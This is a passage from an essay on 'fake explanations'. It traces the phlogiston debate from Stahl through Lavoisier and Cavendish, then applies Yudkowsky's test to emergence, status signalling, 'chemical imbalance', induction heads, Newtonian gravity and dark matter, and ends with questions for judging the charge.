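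Weight was a harder problem. Stahl thought phlogiston was a substance with weight and even tried to measure it, so a metal that lost phlogiston should have become lighter. But metals become heavier when they calcine, iron by more than a third. Chemists had long known of individual cases, and in 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that the gain was general. Guyton thought that phlogiston was lighter than air and so buoyed the metal up. In 1764 another French chemist, Chardenon, had attributed an inherent lightness to phlogiston, and a critic warned him that every astronomer and physicist who believed in gravitation would oppose him. According to Chang, only a few people ever entertained negative weight, though popular accounts often present it as the standard reply. A more common response was to accept that the metal takes something in from the air while its phlogiston escapes.

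Several of the replies had consequences that chemists could check:

| Chemist | Proposal | What should follow | What chemists found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl | A calx is heavier because it is denser | Calces are denser than their metals | Boyle had already found them less dense |
| Antoine Baumé | Fire, which has weight, replaces the phlogiston | A sealed vessel gains weight when a metal calcines inside it | Its weight stays the same |
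| Macquer | The metal absorbs air and gives off phlogiston, which is light | Sunlight through a burning lens restores most calces | Most of them melt into a kind of glass |
| Richard Kirwan | The calx takes up water or fixed air (carbon dioxide) | Calces yield fixed air when heated | They do so only if they contain carbon impurities |

Macquer replied to the result in his row by saying that the sunlight did restore the metal, but that the surrounding air turned it straight back into calx. So Lavoisier repeated the test in air that could not support calcination, and the calces still did not become metal. A chemist could hardly test a theory this way if it fit every outcome. In 1791 Kirwan gave up phlogiston.

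### Lavoisier's Proteus

Two of those refutations, Baumé's and Macquer's, come from Lavoisier's memoir *Reflections on Phlogiston*. Its English translator, Best, says that Lavoisier read it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in June and July 1783 and that it appeared in print in 1786. The first of its two parts attacks phlogiston and ends by calling it a "veritable Proteus", after the sea god who changed shape to avoid capture. The second part is about the nature of heat.

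Lavoisier had good examples. When charcoal burns in a closed vessel, the gas inside gains exactly the weight of the charcoal, so if phlogiston is the part of the charcoal that joins the air, it has weight. When the red calx of mercury turns to metal, the mercury and the gas together weigh exactly what the calx did, so any phlogiston that entered through the glass weighs nothing. His best example concerns causticity, the power to corrode. Phlogiston was supposed to cause it, yet most metals, which are full of phlogiston, have no taste, while their calces can be corrosive. Phlogiston chemists replied that a calx corrodes things because it tends to recover the phlogiston it has lost. They could therefore explain causticity equally well by the presence of phlogiston or by its absence, which is the fault Yudkowsky describes.

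Lavoisier disproved particular versions of the theory. When he complained in the same memoir that nothing could disprove it, he meant that chemists moved from one version to another and kept the name. He wrote that Macquer had "preserved the word without preserving the thing". This is an example of the fitted cause described in the previous section, since the chemists chose the version after seeing the result.

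Chang thinks the complaint is weak. Christian sects contradict one another, he says, but that gives no individual Christian a reason to convert to Scientology. Lavoisier's own allies also disagreed about whether light and heat were the same substance. This is a fair defence of a chemist who kept to one version and accepted its consequences, but not of one who used weightless phlogiston for mercury and heavy phlogiston for charcoal.

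### The oxygen theory by the same test

Chang's more important point is that we should judge phlogiston theory by comparing it with its rival, Lavoisier's theory. Lavoisier also relied on an invisible substance, a fluid of heat he called caloric, and gave it the first chapter of his textbook. In his theory, the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, which releases its caloric as it condenses into the product. This wrongly implied that burning charcoal would produce little heat, because its product is also a gas, and that gunpowder would not burn without oxygen gas around it. Lavoisier also believed that every acid contained oxygen. When muriatic (hydrochloric) acid yielded none, he still listed its unknown base among the elements and trusted that better techniques would eventually extract the oxygen.

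In 1784 Cavendish said he was staying with phlogiston because it "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's". By then he had a new version of the theory, in which oxygen was water deprived of phlogiston and inflammable air was water with phlogiston added. When the two explode together, the extra phlogiston in one makes up for what the other lacks, leaving water. When mercury absorbs oxygen, it in effect loses phlogiston and gains water. With this rule a chemist could translate much of Lavoisier's account into phlogiston and back. Where the translation works, the two theories give each observation the same likelihood, so no experiment can be evidence for one over the other, and phlogiston theory explains no less than Lavoisier's.

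But Cavendish had built the translation to fit results he already knew, and it was less tidy than Chang suggests when he calls this version free of contradictions. In 1785 Cavendish gave two explanations of how nitrous acid forms, one with the extra water and one without it. The only difference he saw was that the acid would be more dilute with the extra water.

Priestley also judged the French chemists' theory by its predictions. They held that the inflammable air released when a metal dissolves in acid comes from water, which they took to be 87 parts oxygen to 13 parts hydrogen. If so, nearly seven times as much oxygen as hydrogen must stay behind. Since they thought that oxygen made things acid, Priestley reasoned that the solution should neutralise more alkali than before, but by their own account it neutralised the same amount. He wrongly concluded that the gas came from the metal, but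 he had derived a quantitative prediction from his opponents' theory and found that it failed.

### Modern defenders

*Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism* (James Ladyman, 2009) argues that phlogiston theory partly captured the real causal structure of the world. Stahl's chemists saw that burning and calcination are the same kind of change, now called oxidation, and that smelting is the reverse, now called reduction. In *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea*, Ball calls phlogiston a mirror image of the oxygen theory, so nearly right that it was hard to discredit. Phlogiston theorists thought that a burning material released a substance, while oxygen theorists thought that it took one in, and for many reactions both would expect the same products.

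Readers of the Sequences have made similar objections. A commenter on *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* complained that the posts on phlogiston attack a straw man, arguing that the theory gave chemists plenty to anticipate and that they abandoned it because its predictions failed. Another reader listed outcomes that phlogiston ruled out: a spell helping wood catch fire, the time of day helping it catch fire, and a fresh candle staying lit in the same air under a jar where another candle has gone out. The third is more specific than the first two, which almost any theory that makes fire depend on materials alone would also rule out, so the first two favour phlogiston over magic but not over oxygen.

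A commenter on *Fake Causality* pointed out that phlogiston chemists expected metals to lose weight when they rust. Another reader, who had been defending the post, conceded that it exaggerates how unfalsifiable the theory was. Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered these objections. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, however, he ranks phlogiston above élan vital, the supposed force that animates living things. He thinks élan vital hardly deserves to be called even a fake explanation.

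*Lost in Innovation*, published on LessWrong in January 2023, compares phlogiston to the electrons that substances give up when they oxidise. It quotes the chemist Gilbert Lewis, who wrote in 1926 that phlogiston theory would have survived if its supporters had said that a burning substance gives its phlogiston to oxygen and then combines with the oxygen. But Macquer had said something similar in 1778, and chemists did not follow him. The post also quotes William Odling, who in 1876 identified phlogiston with potential energy.

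Electrons and energy are different things, an objection Woodstock raised in *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage* against Habashi, another writer who had equated phlogiston with the electron. Woodstock calculates the phlogiston in a reaction as the number of electrons transferred, times a constant, times the voltage, so two reactions that each transfer one electron can involve very different amounts of phlogiston. Modern defenders choose whichever current concept suits the property they have in mind, much as Lavoisier's opponents did.

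### Where the theory bent

A follower of Stahl in 1770, given an unfamiliar calx, would have confidently predicted that charcoal would turn it into metal, that lard might too, and that sand would not. For most calces, those predictions would have been right. But chemists disagreed about whether phlogiston has weight, can pass through glass or makes things corrosive, and a chemist's answer sometimes depended on the last experiment they had seen. The theory constrained anticipation about which materials would restore a calx to metal, but chemists could adjust their account of phlogiston itself to fit the results.

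Yudkowsky asked why fire is hot and bright. Stahl offered little answer to that question beyond saying that things burn because they contain something that makes them burn. Lavoisier also thought this was little to offer, and wrote that nothing could be more natural than to say it and that Stahl would never have become famous if he had stopped there.

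## How the terms are used and when the charge is fair

Lavoisier's remark about Stahl echoes Molière's joke about the bachelor who says opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Yudkowsky cites the joke in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* as an instance of the fault he found in phlogiston. The physicist Richard Feynman gave a modern example in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). While reviewing school textbooks for California, he found one that showed children a wind-up toy, a car and a boy on a bicycle, asked what made each of them go, and answered "energy makes it go". Feynman complained that a nonsense word would have taught the children just as much, and that one could just as well say energy makes it stop.

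Molière and Feynman were mocking different faults. Feynman's "energy" fits a toy that stops as well as one that goes. Molière's "dormitive virtue" is circular, but anyone who believes in it expects the next patient who takes opium to fall asleep. The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and he thought that even this answer gives a little. It places the cause in the opium rather than in the doctor's soothing manner or the late hour, and a trial with dummy pills could prove it wrong. So "dormitive virtue" is a very poor explanation, but not quite a fake one by Yudkowsky's definition.

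Circular answers also turn up in research. Hommel (2019) argues in *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* that many of the "mechanisms" psychologists offer only place a phenomenon in a broader category that nobody understands any better, or list the conditions in which it tends to occur. But a list of conditions passes Yudkowsky's test, because an experimenter can use it to predict when to expect the effect.

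### Stopsigns, mysterious answers and fake reductionism

The Sequences name several related faults, and readers often use the names interchangeably. The LessWrong Wiki's *Semantic stopsign*, for example, defines a stopsign as a meaningless generic explanation and lists *Fake Explanations* among the posts about it.

A semantic stopsign is a word that ends questioning. Yudkowsky took the idea from Jonathan Wallace, who suggested that when people ask what caused the universe, "God!" keeps them from asking where God came from. The other example in *Semantic Stopsigns* is an acquaintance who answered every question about governing future technologies with "Liberal democracy!" If someone had proposed handing the problem to Coca-Cola, he would have asked at once how well the company had handled such problems before. Commenters protested that liberal democracy has a better record than anything else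 people have tried. That may be true, but a person can give a substantive, even correct, answer and still refuse to look further. A fake explanation also doesn't have to end questioning. Priestley kept changing his account of oxygen to suit his latest results, and he went on experimenting.

A mysterious answer treats the cause as beyond explanation. Yudkowsky's example is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Someone who explains a moving hand by élan vital cannot say in advance whether the hand will give off heat or absorb it. Yudkowsky lists four signs of such an answer:

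- It stops curiosity instead of guiding anticipation.
- The supposed cause has no moving parts.
- Its supporters are proud of their ignorance.
- The phenomenon is as mysterious afterwards as it was before.

Commenters pointed out that the same post calls Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea a major blow to vitalism, even though no evidence can count against a theory that fits every outcome. Yudkowsky granted the point and replied that every such doctrine rules out one experience, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. Another reader thought vitalism might have ruled out more. If it implied that chemists could never make urea from non-living matter, it was an ordinary theory that turned out to be false.

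Someone is guilty of fake reductionism when they know that science has explained something but don't know the explanation. In *Fake Reductionism*, from March 2008, Yudkowsky discusses Keats, who lamented in *Lamia* that the rainbow now belonged to "the dull catalogue of common things". Yudkowsky guesses that Keats could not have sketched why a rainbow appears only when the sun is behind the viewer, or why it forms an arc. If so, Keats lacked the true and detailed explanation that already existed. Robin Hanson was bothered that Keats wasn't there to defend himself, and another reader thought the poet was only using a familiar complaint for effect.

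### Yudkowsky's own accusation

Readers had told Yudkowsky that it was easy to mock discarded theories in hindsight, so on 26 August 2007 he chose a current one. *The Futility of Emergence* attacks explaining things by calling them emergent, which usually means that they arise from the interaction of many simpler parts. Taken literally, that description fits everything larger than a quark, so someone who calls a market crash emergent has said only that it is larger than a quark.

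Yudkowsky's main target is the claim that intelligence is emergent. He suggests deleting the word to see whether the meaning changes. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" means the same without "emergent". He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. Similarly, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, according to general relativity, but nobody would explain gravity by "arisence".

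A commenter asked whether superconductivity and ferromagnetism were perfect examples of emergent phenomena. Yudkowsky replied yes, and "so are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism". Explaining a metal's behavior as "emergent" assigns the same probability to its superconducting as to its not superconducting.

The exchange came up again in June 2025 under *Is Emergence Magic?*, where a commenter argued that Yudkowsky had attacked confused users of the word and ignored its leading proponents. When he criticized vitalism, he had at least quoted Kelvin. The complaint is fair, because calling something emergent can rule things out. Someone who calls a starling flock's shape emergent denies that a lead bird directs it, and someone who calls life emergent usually denies that it needed a designer. "Emergence" is therefore a fake answer to how neurons produce intelligence, but a real answer,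 true or false, to whether anything directs the whole.

### What others have accused

The charge of fake explanation is easy to accept in some cases. A commenter on *Fake Causality* noted that Deepak Chopra, a writer on alternative medicine, had used "quantum leap" in a conversation with Richard Dawkins to explain the origin of life, the origin of language and jumps in the fossil record. Chopra finally said the phrase was a metaphor.

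*The Futility of Status and Signalling*, from November 2022, makes the charge against LessWrong's own community, where people often explain behaviour as a bid for status. On this view, people who buy luxury goods are signalling status, and people who don't are "counter-signalling", so the theory fits both. The post adds that accusing an opponent of signalling derails arguments, because every public statement is a signal of some kind. The accusation is therefore always partly right, but it doesn't address what the opponent said.

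A commenter replied by predicting that someone who seeks status will be annoyed when a manager passes on their idea without crediting them, and will sometimes mention their own accomplishments. Someone who does neither probably isn't seeking status. The post's author accepted this and limited the charge to the claim that *all* human behaviour is status-seeking. That narrower charge holds. Both claims go by the same name, so people can easily credit the claim about all behaviour with the successes of the more modest one.

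"Chemical imbalance" is ambiguous in the same way. In May 2021, a LessWrong user linked to *Fake Causality* and asked whether it was fake causality to say that a chemical imbalance causes depression. The user reasoned that every emotion is some chemical state of the brain, and asked what the phrase predicts. *Chemical Imbalance* (2015), on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, had already described a "bandwagon" of critics that included *The New Yorker*, the BBC and *The New York Times*.

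In *The Tautology of "Chemical Imbalance"*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that whether a lack of serotonin causes depression is a legitimate empirical question, but he calls the claim that a chemical imbalance causes it a thinly veiled tautology. The charge of fake explanation therefore applies to the vaguer phrase but not to the serotonin theory, which researchers can test and reject. A research review that Caplan quotes links the vague phrase to pessimism about recovery and suggests that it may discourage people from stopping antidepressants. Like the invented "Depathapy", the phrase changes people's expectations without giving them grounds for the new ones.

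One reply to the 2021 question defended the phrase as a working hypothesis, using a story about scientists of two centuries ago who receive a cash machine that runs Windows 95. They can measure voltages but know nothing about software. Raising one supply from 3.3 to 3.6 volts speeds up slow programs and causes more freezes, and they diagnose a "voltage imbalance". Their diagnosis misses the malware and the worn-out circuits, but they know something about what happens at 3.6 volts, which they could not have learnt from the diagnosis alone.

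A February 2023 post on definitions in AI safety, which also links to *Fake Causality*, describes a similar confusion over "induction heads". These are components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier, the model expects B when A appears again. Some researchers define an induction head by how well it performs on repeated random sequences, and others by the internal circuit that produces the behavior. The post's author often meets people who confuse the two definitions and so think that researchers understand the insides of large models better than they do. The warning is sound, because someone who uses the performance definition and says that a model continues patterns because it has induction heads has given much the same answer as Molière's bachelor. They have said roughly where the ability lies but not how it works.

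*The compulsion for pseudo mechanisms*, from July 2025, makes the broadest accusation, that people feel compelled to explain things and use whatever metaphor is current. It quotes the historian Georges Vigarello on tiredness, which Europeans have blamed in turn on lost bodily fluids, understimulated fibres, spent energy and, most recently, something like a fault in a computer's messages. These explanations weren't fake in Yudkowsky's sense, though they look arbitrary, because each suggested a remedy that could fail: drinking liquids, taking tonics, eating more calories or relaxing. The post makes a better point when it recommends finding stable patterns in the data before proposing a mechanism, as Mendel did when he worked out laws of inheritance without explaining how inheritance happens.

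Readers were still using these posts in 2026. A reading group at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California, linked to *Fake Causality*, *Semantic Stopsigns* and *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* for its meeting on 3 March. A post in May about reasoning through one's own health problems also linked to *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*.

### Gravity and dark matter

Newton had no mechanism for gravity and admitted that he did not know its cause. Leibniz complained that he had brought back the "occult qualities" of medieval philosophy, the kind of explanation Molière mocked. Newton's force also has one of Yudkowsky's four signs of a mysterious answer, since it has no moving parts.

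Newton's law of gravity makes precise predictions. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Earth's pull there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker than at the Earth's surface. Objects near the surface accelerate at 9.8 m/s², so the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at about 0.0027 m/s². Its actual acceleration can be calculated from the radius and period of its orbit. With *r* = 384,000 km and *T* = 27.3 days, 4π²*r*/*T*² is also about 0.0027 m/s². If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the prediction would have been 60 times too small.

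An explanation can therefore lack a mechanism without being fake. *Reductionism is not the ultimate tool for causal inference* gives a general reason: a mechanism is itself made of causal claims, so anyone who requires a mechanism for every causal claim will need further mechanisms for the claims inside the first one. Of Yudkowsky's four signs, only the failure to guide anticipation is enough to show that an explanation is fake.

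Dark matter is harder to judge, and a commenter on *Fake Causality* asked whether phlogiston was much worse. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit too fast for the amount of matter astronomers can see, so astronomers infer that there is more matter they can't see. On its own, this inference fits a cause to its effect. Astronomers choose the amount of unseen matter to match the speeds, so they can't also count the speeds as a successful prediction.

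Another reader replied that dark matter has since passed tests, citing the Bullet Cluster, where two clusters of galaxies have passed through each other. Most of their ordinary matter is hot gas, which collided and lagged behind the galaxies. Mass bends light, so if the gas were most of the mass, light should bend most around the gas. Astronomers found that it bends most near the galaxies, as they would expect if most of the mass were something that hardly collides. They could run this test without knowing what dark matter is made of.

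### The defence of placeholders

The commenter who raised dark matter called both it and phlogiston "place-holders for our ignorance" that don't prevent further investigation. An earlier comment in the thread had explained that such a name might help by grouping everything that involves fire under one word, which narrows the search for an explanation even if nobody can yet deduce any new result from the word. A much later commenter asked whether a model is still useful if it only narrows down which hypotheses are worth trying. *The compulsion for pseudo mechanisms* argues that it is, because even an arbitrary mechanism gives people a question specific enough to investigate.

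A doctor who gives one name to the unexplained illness of three patients has a reason to ask what all three ate. The name explains nothing yet, because it doesn't make any particular food a more likely cause, but it implies that the three cases have the same cause, which could be false. Phlogiston chemists made such a claim about burning, calcination and breathing, and they were right that the three belong together.

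The reply to this defence is that the mistake is to treat the name as an answer. One commenter made this complaint about "phlogiston", taking the word to mean "that which makes stuff burn". The doctor would make the same mistake by telling the families that the new syndrome had caused the illness, and then stopping the investigation. To reconcile the two positions, one reader suggested asking where someone's confidence comes from. It may come from counting the same evidence twice, or from comparing the available explanations and choosing the best, which can be legitimate. The defence and the reply are compatible, since a word can be a placeholder for one person and a fake explanation for another, as with "heat conduction".

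### Questions for a suspected fake explanation

Yudkowsky warned readers of *Semantic Stopsigns* not to turn "Oh, it's just a stopsign!" into an all-purpose reply to things they dislike. "Fake explanation" can become one just as easily. These questions help to test the charge:

- **What would surprise the person who gave the explanation?** The physics student could have answered by saying which side of the next plate would be warmer.
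- **Would they have said the same if the opposite had happened?** Someone who explains both buying and not buying luxury goods by status would have.
- **Which version do they mean, and did they choose it before seeing the result?** Low serotonin and "chemical imbalance" need separate verdicts.
- **Can they explain it without the word?** A physicist can do this for "gravity", and many people can't for "emergence".
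- **What do they plan to find out next?** Someone using a placeholder should have an answer, such as what the three patients ate.
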